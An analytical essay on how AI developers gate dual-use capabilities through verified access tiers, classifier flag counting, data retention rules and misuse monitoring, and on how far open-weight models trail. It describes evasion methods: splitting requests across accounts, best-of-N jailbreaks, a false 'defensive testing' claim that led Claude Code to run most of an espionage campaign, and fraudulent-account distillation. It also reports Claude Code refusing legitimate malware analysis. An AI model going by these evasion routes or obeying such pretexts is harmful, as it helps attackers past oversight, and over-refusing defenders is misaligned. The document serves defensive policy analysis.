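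The switch applies least privilege by limiting when safeguards are relaxed as well as who can relax them. The engineer can do her routine coding under standard safeguards and relax them only while working on the exploit, which limits the damage from a careless prompt. The switch does little against a thief who has taken over her account, since the thief can turn it on too.

Even access at the level in the last row doesn't guarantee an answer. OpenAI explains that the system may still block or slow a request, or send it to another model, if the request looks offensive or too ambiguous. The model may also decline. A Red user's requests are therefore still inspected, but less strictly.

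OpenAI adds several controls against stolen or shared access. It requires individual Blue users to use a hardware key and does not accept a credential stored on a phone instead. A user who removes the key can lose approval and has to verify their identity again. OpenAI also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from an allowlist of network addresses.

The allowlist brings back network location, the test that zero trust was meant to replace, but only as an added condition. Requests from the organisation's network still need a key for its account. Someone who steals a key must also find a way to send requests from that network.

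OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak, build it into their own products or pass requests through it for anyone else. Otherwise thousands of unchecked users could gain access through one approved company. A company that wants to serve outsiders has to use a separate partner programme.

### Who decides and what enforces the decision

NIST's distinction between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point helps to show where these systems could fail. Neither company describes its software in those terms, so the match is approximate. A request for GPT-6 Cyber passes through roughly these stages:

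1. OpenAI's reviewers approve the organisation for Red and for this model.
2. The organisation's administrator turns on Red for one project.
3. The engineer sends a request from that project and asks for Red access.
4. OpenAI's system compares the request with the approvals, the project's settings and the address allowlist. This is the policy decision point.
5. The system either rejects the request or passes it to the model with reduced refusals. This is the policy enforcement point.
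6. The remaining safeguards examine the content, and may still stop the request or the answer.

The fourth step resembles a criteria-based algorithm because every condition has to hold, so a security key can't make up for an unlisted address. The sixth step has no real equivalent on a file server, because only the model generates its answers on demand.

The developer approves an organisation, but the customer's administrator chooses which employees get access. Both companies let large customers restrict access to particular groups. But on Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, so a company that wants to apply least privilege has to buy a different plan.

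The two systems also respond to changes differently. OpenAI says that changes to a project's settings can take up to 15 minutes to apply, so an administrator who discovers a thief may have to wait that long to block them. In Anthropic's developer console, if a Red Team customer exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. This is inconvenient, but a mistake leaves the customer with too little access rather than too much.

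Tiers can also reduce a user's access below the standard level. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk.

### Blocked biology

Honest users can lose a lot of access when a developer has no good way to tell them from malicious ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice. Researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either could look much like preparation for an attack, and people who want a weapon know how to present their work as ordinary research.

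Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved any fallback. That average covers all users, including the many who never ask about biology or security. A virologist could have encountered a fallback in nearly every session without changing the figure much.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly helped doctors, students and people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus, and Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

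The 85% is a large improvement, but it measures only one kind of error. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't report how often the classifier failed to trigger, so readers can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic replies to its critics that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months, even from people with no interest in biology. This is a reasonable defence of the launch, and it fits the rule that a developer should refuse even a mostly honest group when the possible harm is great enough. But the defence gets weaker the longer scientists have no other way to get access.

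The Life Sciences Verification Program gives scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit professional research, while the cyber safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1. It expanded the programme later in the autumn. Without figures on how many scientists have applied or been accepted, it is hard to say how much the programme has closed the gap in scientists' access.

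Tiered access is also spreading to more specialised tools. In January 2026, NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework for managing access to biological AI tools, the kind of software that Feldman and colleagues wanted institutions to vouch for.

### Costs to defenders

Security staff had similar complaints. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help explain how a piece of malware stole login credentials. The malware searched for Claude Code's own files, among others. Claude Code refused and linked to the verification programme. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post by someone who attacks systems to test them, also describes running into the new blocks in April.

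Two anecdotes don't show how common the problem was, but malware analysis and penetration testing are central to defenders' work. Anthropic has since included malware analysis in the tier that is easiest to join. It also reports that, for users outside the programme, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupted Claude Code sessions about 60% less often than Fable 5's did.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises two broader objections. One is that customers depend on safeguards they don't operate. A customer's security team can't adjust a classifier that blocks an urgent investigation. The other is that Mythos required approval and a lot of money, which widened the divide between rich and poor organisations.

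The early participants in OpenAI's programme include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, which supports the second objection. Both developers have responded with subsidies. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for security work, and Anthropic committed $35 million for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has also cut its prices. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), less than Mythos 5 did and the same as the public Fable 5.2. For a small company, the evidence needed for a higher tier may now be a bigger obstacle than the price.

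Tiered access puts people who work alone at a disadvantage. Individuals can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but both companies reserve their more permissive tiers for organisations, with a few exceptions at OpenAI. The disadvantage is greatest with GPT-6.2 Astra, because only Red users get reduced refusals on it. An independent researcher with a long record of reporting flaws therefore gets the same safeguards on that model as an anonymous member of the public.

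There are good reasons to prefer organisations to individuals, because organisations can supervise their staff and have contracts and a reputation to lose. But a new testing firm with two certified employees may be less trustworthy than a well-known independent researcher. OpenAI said it was working to bring reduced refusals on the earlier GPT-6 Astra to Blue users. By the end of November it had done so only for Blue users inside an organisation approved for Red.

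### What the vetting proves

Applicants to the lower tiers need little proof of good character. An individual applying for Defense Access verifies their identity, describes their security work and accepts the terms. Evidence of experience can speed up the review, but Anthropic does not list it as a requirement. A criminal with a genuine passport could claim to do bug bounty work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

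Light checks are reasonable for this tier if the developer can later detect misuse, because the tier's permissions are moderate. These permissions include help with confirming flaws, which an attacker would value, but not with developing exploits.

Red Team Access is harder to obtain by fraud. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. However, the evidence is mainly about the firm and is of little help in judging whether a given employee is honest.

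Anthropic also learns little from it about the target. An internal testing team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI makes customers responsible for staying within their authorisation. In both cases the developer mostly takes the customer's word. Asking the engineer to place a random code on the payment server would provide stronger proof for that system, but would slow down a firm that tests hundreds of systems.

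Vetting can also fail because of ordinary technical faults. OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Blue accounts because of a fault in its verification process, and asked the users to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say how many accounts were involved or whether any had misused the access.

### The US government's part

Governments can also control who has access to a model. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to both. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations at first, although the Glasswing expansion in June had covered more than 15 countries.

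The government still works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic sets no target for how long this takes. It mentions no government role in reviewing customers for the two lower tiers.

A government may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. This knowledge helps to screen out front organisations. But a power company in another country may have to wait for a decision in Washington before it can test its own systems with the best tools. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the government to include more international partners as quickly as possible.

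An applicant's own government can also affect whether it gets access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the risk that someone could legally compel it to share the access and the risk that it would pass capabilities on to military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm with honest staff, excellent controls and a legitimate purpose can therefore still be refused because of where it operates or whom it serves.

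## Account-level misuse detection

When a developer approves a security firm for a higher access tier, it relies on what it knew about the firm at the time of the application. The firm may later hire a dishonest tester, or a thief may steal its login. Most users of public models never go through a review. Developers therefore monitor what accounts do once they have access.

Account-level misuse detection means judging an account by its pattern of use over time as well as by single exchanges (one request and the model's answer). This resembles NIST's contextual evaluation of a company's staff.

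### From a score to a ban

Details differ between developers, but the process usually has four stages:

1. **Score each exchange.** A classifier estimates how likely the exchange is to be part of something harmful. A score above a set threshold counts as a flag.
2. **Combine the evidence.** Software adds up the account's flags and considers them together with other signals, such as the payment method, the user's location, links to other accounts and the purpose the user declared. A payment card shared with a banned account makes the flags more worrying. A verified job in malware analysis makes them less so.
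3. **Review the worst cases.** A person reads the flagged exchanges and decides whether they have an innocent explanation.
4. **Respond.** The developer can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

The second stage can reveal harm that no single exchange contains. Suppose the criminal who has the stolen code for the shop's payment server spreads the work over a week. On Monday they ask how the code checks the length of a card number. On Tuesday they ask for a program that sends badly formed orders to a test server, and on Thursday for a script that copies a database table into a compressed file. On Friday they ask how to upload a large file slowly. Programmers routinely ask for each of these things, but together the requests look like preparation for a theft.

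The four requests may still be innocent, since the shop's engineer could send them while testing the shop's defences. The history gives the reviewer a reason to look, but the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a verified employer, to tell the engineer from an attacker.

Some attacks work by repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that checks each prompt separately gives the attacker hundreds of chances, but the pattern is obvious when the prompts are viewed together in the account's history.

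Monitoring can also catch behaviour that the user never wanted. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that looks for AI agents going beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

### A worked example

The following example is invented and assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, so a mistake on one exchange doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

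A developer has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Each benign account makes 100 exchanges, and a classifier has a 0.1% chance of falsely flagging each exchange. Each malicious account makes 20 harmful exchanges, and the classifier has a 30% chance of flagging each one. The developer has to decide how many flags an account needs before a person reviews it.

| Flags needed | Benign accounts reviewed | Malicious accounts reviewed (of 100) | Malicious share of all reviews |
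|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 950,000 | Nearly 100 | 0.01% |
| 2 | About 46,000 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 3 | About 1,500 | 96 | 6% |
| 4 | About 36 | 89 | 71% |

A classifier that misses 70% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags one benign exchange in a thousand can still be useful if the provider waits for several flags before acting on an account. Acting on a single flag would affect almost a tenth of all customers. Requiring three flags would cut the number of innocent people affected by more than 99% and lose only four of the attackers. At half an hour per review, the three-flag rule would take about 800 hours of work, compared with roughly 475,000 for the one-flag rule.

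An attacker can evade the rule by spreading the same 20 exchanges over ten accounts, because each account then makes only two, too few to reach three flags.

The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open extra accounts. An attacker can open ten in a few minutes if each needs only an email address, but needs ten identities if each requires a passport and a selfie. The developer can also look for links between accounts. If it notices that all ten use the same payment card and counts their flags together, the chance of reaching three flags goes back up to 96%.

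### When errors are not independent

In practice, false positives fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic warns that safety classifiers on its public models may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to confirm that an exploit works.

Suppose 10,000 of the benign accounts in the example belong to virologists and security staff, and the classifier falsely flags 5% of their exchanges. About 88% of these accounts would reach three flags. The developer would have about 8,800 more innocent accounts to review, nearly six times as many as from all the other benign accounts together, and they would belong to the people with the best reasons to use the model. Raising the threshold for everyone would spare some of them but let more attackers through. A verified tier would work better, because the developer could expect virology flags from a virologist and focus reviewers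 on flags that don't fit the user's job.

Missed attacks also cluster, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, 70 of the 100 attackers have a method that always works and the other 30 have one that never does. The classifier still catches 30% of harmful exchanges overall, but the three-flag rule finds 30 attackers instead of 96.

A fixed limit on flags also works badly for busy accounts. A programmer whose software makes 10,000 harmless exchanges would collect about ten false flags, so a limit of three would catch nearly every heavy user. The developer could instead divide the number of flags by the number of exchanges, but then an attacker could hide 20 harmful exchanges among 9,980 ordinary ones. That account would average about 16 flags, and about one in twenty innocent accounts of the same size would collect at least that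 many by chance.

Better scoring can recover some of this loss, for example by giving more weight to severe flags or to several flags on the same subject. The table is still much too optimistic as a forecast, but it shows why a weak classifier can be useful when there are many chances to detect misuse.

### Harms that take many requests

When Claude 2 and GPT-4 were among the leading models, some AI safety researchers argued that developers could prevent most catastrophic misuse even though models were easy to jailbreak and a decade of research had done little to change that. They thought this was possible if the harm required many requests and developers could ban, and ideally prosecute, anyone they caught.

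Their main case was a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but has no top experts. Such a group needs something like many hours of expert advice to find workable ideas and get past obstacles in the laboratory. They estimated that the group would need at least hundreds of requests to get this advice.

The developer would remove the most relevant biology from the main model's training data. It would offer a separate biology model to users who need one, and run several monitoring models alongside it. Suppose people can review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and this review catches a skilled attacker's harmful request 5% of the time. The chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful requests is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 99.4% for 100 requests.

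Catching an attacker once is enough only if it stops them, which requires identity checks. A banned user who can open a new account in five minutes starts again with a clean history and knows a little more about what the monitors detect. If the account is tied to the user's real name, they can't return as easily and may have to deal with the police.

The arithmetic also assumes independent errors, so it would not hold if an attacker found a reliable way past every monitor. The researchers answered that an attacker can't practise much on the real system without getting banned. They acknowledged that attackers could practise elsewhere, so they proposed a test in which a team of biologists and AI specialists would know the defences in outline and could rehearse on open-weight models. The developer would pass if making about 50 varied weapons requests would very probably get the team caught.

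Monitoring that succeeds 99.4% of the time can still fail if enough people try, since about one in 200 separate groups would get through. The researchers therefore suggested watching the number of attempts directly. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build a weapon with the model, the developer should shut down access or make the monitoring much more reliable.

For cybercrime, the researchers expected a model to do harm mainly by making hackers' work cheaper, since thousands of people already hack for a living. They guessed that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal requests below 100,000, which works out at $1,000 of damage per request. That limit would let the developer miss many more criminal requests than in biology. If the estimated damage grew too large, the developer could start requiring identity checks.

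This part of the argument is now weaker, because the Zero Energy test showed that a model can break into a well-secured simulated network within hours and at little cost. An AI agent makes many calls to the model during such an attack, so monitors still get many chances to detect it. But they have only hours to react, so a weekly review of suspicious accounts would come too late.

The biology argument depends most on how many requests an attacker needs. With ten requests instead of 100, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 40%, and with one request it is 5%. The researchers doubted that a few brilliant answers would help much with a weapon but recognised that they might be wrong. Critics replied that models would eventually surpass human experts in some dangerous subjects. A handful of answers might then be enough, and governments, which can hire human experts today, would have a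 reason to attack the safeguards. Counting flags would then give little protection, and the developer would have to stop the first harmful answer or not offer the capability.

Another objection is that careful developers may lose customers to competitors unless the same rules apply to all of them. A biology student who keeps getting suspended over an innocent vaccine project may switch to a company with looser safeguards, even if it charges more.

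### Espionage through Claude Code

The best-known case of account misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the discovery to the company's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse.

The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that attackers used Claude Code in mid-September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts.

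According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group.

This is the kind of unsupported claim of authorisation that makes dual-use requests difficult to judge. A developer that verified security firms could have asked for proof, although a front company might have supplied it. The account history gave Anthropic other evidence against the claim, because a real testing firm is unlikely to have permission from 30 unrelated organisations, some of them government agencies.

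The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also notified the victims, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added new classifiers. It was still developing tools for early detection. The account-level work stopped the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some organisations.

A larger case followed within a year. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking each session separately would have missed much of this, since a password might be stolen in one session and used in another.

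The malware catalogue Malpedia tags Anthropic's September report with 37 numbered threat groups, so these two cases are far from the only ones. Nobody can work out a success rate from such reports, because they omit the attackers the developer never noticed.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation is training a less capable model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic complained that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) presents these figures as Anthropic's allegation.

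The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many could have passed for ordinary busy customers. The content of their requests would not have exposed them either, because the harm came from all the exchanges combined. A single request to solve a programming problem step by step is harmless, even when a competitor sends it.

VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that DeepSeek made over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. MiniMax switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release. The accounts mixed this traffic with legitimate requests, as does the attacker who hides 20 harmful exchanges among thousands. Anthropic traced the campaigns to the three companies through connected internet addresses, payment patterns and other metadata.

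So the evidence that worked best had little to do with what the users wrote, but it took a long time to accumulate. By the time Anthropic published its findings, the companies already had 16 million answers, which a ban can't take back. Accounts were also easy to get. Under the three-flag rule, 24,000 accounts could make 48,000 plainly harmful requests, two each, without any account reaching the limit.

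Anthropic has also seen attackers steal or misuse the credentials of business customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The real customer passed every identity check on such an account, so a change in behaviour may be the only sign of the theft.

### Zero data retention

To look for a pattern over a month, a developer needs some record of that month. When customers' software uses OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI keeps logs of that use for up to 30 days by default. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results.

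Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't let an AI provider store their prompts and outputs, because their prompts contain other people's confidential information. They often have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not store either. The provider can still run a classifier on each exchange before discarding it.

Under such arrangements, Anthropic still kept the classifier results. These are enough to apply a three-flag rule, which only requires counting flags. But in the worked example, about 1,600 accounts reach three flags and only 96 are malicious, and a reviewer who has the flags but not the conversations can't tell which 96. The developer also can't search old conversations after it learns of a new kind of attack.

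Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for the models it classes as Mythos-level, which include the public Fable models, even for business customers that previously had zero retention. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the data. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, including those of customers with its older form of zero retention.

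Deletion still helps a patient attacker. If the attacker in the example makes two harmful requests a month, the classifier will flag about six of the 20 over ten months. The other 14, which might have made the attacker's purpose clear, are deleted month by month.

### Letting the customer keep the history

OpenAI saw an opening in its rival's policy. In August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports, it said it could offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing:

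1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related exchanges together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

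A version for customers without their own storage keeps the content at OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after developing it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. The system had reached public beta by late November. Conversations stay in the customer's own cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. A flag produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's staff investigate it.

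These designs remove much of the conflict between privacy and detection. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes the same point about OpenAI's system in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS, and adds that the technology is feasible but the hard part is verifying an alert.

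This division of labour makes sense for a bank, whose staff know which employee should be testing which server and have permission to read the documents involved. The bank also wants to know at once if someone has stolen its login.

Sending misuse alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. A front company that receives its own alerts can learn from them which requests to avoid. Banks must keep this kind of warning from customers they report. OpenAI at least gets a signal too and can close the account, though it has to judge the case without reading it. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which reduces the risk but again makes protection depend on the initial vetting.

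Detection is also harder when an attacker uses stolen accounts at several companies, because each victim's storage would hold only part of the history. Anthropic says effective detection has to connect activity across accounts, but does not explain in its announcement how it will do so when the accounts belong to different customers with different encryption keys.

Customers also have to trust that the automated systems keep the developer's staff out. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and hardware that can prove which software it is running give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are a problem because they can change what the system reveals after the customer has checked it.

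Both companies can still look at conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, provided it gives written notice first. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag.

The companies also monitor accounts most closely where they relax safeguards most, so a security firm that wants fewer refusals accepts more scrutiny. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires data retention and, by default, human review of flags, with exceptions for some customers. OpenAI does not include zero retention in its Daybreak programme, and a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must first set up Private Safety Processing.

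Individuals have less choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. A novelist who asks about poisons and a user who treats a chatbot as a therapist have conversations as private as those of many banks, but they can't keep the records in their own storage.

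## Does the security precedent carry over to AI?

Companies that adopted access control went on inspecting content, so their experience supports using both. A stronger claim is that AI developers should rely mainly on access control and keep filters as a backup. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Filters cannot reliably read every harmful output.
2. For dual-use work, the risk depends more on who receives help than on what it says.
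3. Developers can tell legitimate users apart at an acceptable cost.
4. Dangerous capability stays behind the developer's gate.
5. Control at the gate still matters after the answer is delivered.

All five are roughly true of a company protecting its files. They hold much less evenly for AI.

### 1. Filters cannot read everything

DLP scanners can't read encrypted files, and the filters on biology tools miss proteins that resemble nothing in their databases. But the comparison with DLP somewhat understates what AI filters can do. A thief can encrypt a customer list before it reaches the company's scanner, and the theft works even though nothing on the network can read the file. An AI model, however, has to understand a request to help with it. If a criminal writes in cipher, the model must decipher the message, and a filter built on an equally capable model can do the same.

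This makes unreadable text a smaller problem, but a filter still can't predict what a new protein would do in the body, or examine all of a project that an attacker has split between accounts.

The premise is true, but it supports access control less than it seems to. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten is worth having, and its failure to stop the tenth doesn't show that checking users would have worked better.

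### 2. Who receives the help

Vulnerability testing fits this premise well, since the engineer and the criminal want the same code. Access control suits companies so well because much of their confidential data fits the premise too. A payroll file, for example, is harmless within the payroll department but does a good deal of harm outside it.

Other content is harmful in anyone's hands. No job requires fake nude pictures of a classmate, or a message written to drive a particular person to suicide. In the earlier formula, the benefit to a legitimate sender (*B*) is zero, so the highest acceptable share of malicious senders, *B*/(*B* + *H*), is also zero. The developer should refuse everyone and has no reason to check users' identities. Content inspection is the right tool here, and it is easier to do because the filter needs no exceptions for professionals.

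Even for dual-use work, an answer may not stay with the person who received it. The engineer might save the exploit on a laptop that somebody steals. Developers can require customers to secure their devices, but some copies will still leak. A leaked exploit for one shop's server can do limited damage, and the shop can end the danger by fixing the flaw. A leaked method for making a virus spread more easily could harm people anywhere, for decades. The recipient's identity therefore matters most when a single leak would be tolerable, and the content matters more as the possible harm grows.

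### 3. Telling users apart

The shop knows its engineer far better than an AI developer can. It interviewed her, called her previous employer and gave her the job of looking after the payment server. Her manager knows that she is testing the server this week and would wonder why she was testing somebody else's. The shop also manages her laptop and can dismiss her if she abuses her access.

A service open to the public has almost none of this knowledge and may have millions of users to assess. NIST's zero trust principles do not directly apply to such a service.

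A developer may know little about its users. In June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to suspend the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were US persons. Intent is much harder to establish than nationality, which people can prove with government documents.

Imperfect checks can still be useful. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an access tier and 1,000 of them are malicious. If the developer approves 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, the tier will have 94,050 honest users and 100 malicious ones. The malicious share falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.1% of users.

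Under the earlier rule, the developer could answer these users if the harm of helping a malicious one is at most about 940 times the benefit of helping an honest one. Without the checks, the limit would be 99 times. The checks raise it by a factor of 9.5 because they approve 95% of honest applicants but only 10% of malicious ones. Checks this good would justify somewhat riskier help, but not help with anything that could kill thousands of people. They would also turn away 4,950 honest applicants.

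A developer can do better by relying on what an employer knows about its staff. It can approve an organisation and let its administrator choose which staff get access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, or ask a university to vouch for its scientists. The security precedent then carries over fairly well, because somebody who knows the user makes the decision, but it applies badly to individuals who apply alone. Banks check huge numbers of individuals, but the evidence that this stops much crime is poor.

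Checking each request also reduces users' privacy. Ansari points out that it is far more intrusive than checking each training run, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. The premise is therefore reasonable for established organisations but doubtful for the general public, which helps to explain why both companies leave some filters on even for approved users.

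### 4. Keeping the capability behind the gate

The shop's customer list exists only where the shop or a thief has put it, and a rival can't recreate it by working hard. But an AI developer's rival can build a model with much the same abilities. If the rival publishes that model, the first developer's access controls no longer limit who can use those abilities.

A model can also be stolen. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files, so the developer has to protect them with the same kinds of controls that any other company uses. Their size helps a little, because large transfers are hard to hide in ordinary traffic. The weights of Moonshot's model Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. A foreign intelligence service might still steal a model's weights with patience or a bribed insider. Ansari, who rated 20 ways to govern the use of trained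 models, found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

A competitor can also distill the model without access to its weights. Forkast reports that White House official Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable on a large scale.

#### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the most common way around the gate, because anyone can download them legally. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the closed models' lead, since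 laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The gap in hacking skills seems somewhat longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it 4 to 7 months behind closed models, whereas open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a different cyber index. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that index, just below Claude Mythos Preview's 165, but by then the best closed models had reached 171.

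A criminal who can't get an exploit from Claude could therefore turn to a model nearly as good as the one Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. That model would be unlikely to refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The cost would also be modest, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models.

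*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from the Firefox browser. The code for a security fix can become public before users receive the repaired version, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious website, but because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, its developer could not have stopped the attacker by closing an account.

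#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less able to help hackers by removing cyberattack material from its training text and practice tasks. It published the weights on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

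| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the gain the new version would otherwise have made over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Much of the skill of exploiting software probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises coding results close to those of the best closed models.

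A jailbreak can't bring out an ability that the cuts removed, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. Other researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, an older open-weight model, with less than $200 of computing. Teaching a model skills it never learned should be harder than removing its refusals, but it is unclear how much harder it would be for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

An attacker who found the released model too weak could also use DeepSeek's. Moonshot had the narrower goal of not publishing weights that extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. It succeeded by its own test. A developer that follows this rule adds little to the danger, but the limit still rises whenever another developer ignores it.

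#### What a few months are worth

The premise is therefore false in the long term, at least for hacking. Defenders of access control can reply that a delay is still valuable. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, and six months is enough for the shop to find and fix the flaw in its payment server if its engineer gets the help she needs. If she can't qualify for a stronger tier, she gets little benefit from the delay.

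Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay matters so much. Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert nervously stood by most of the argument, but conceded that "fine" might understate the expense and hard work ahead.

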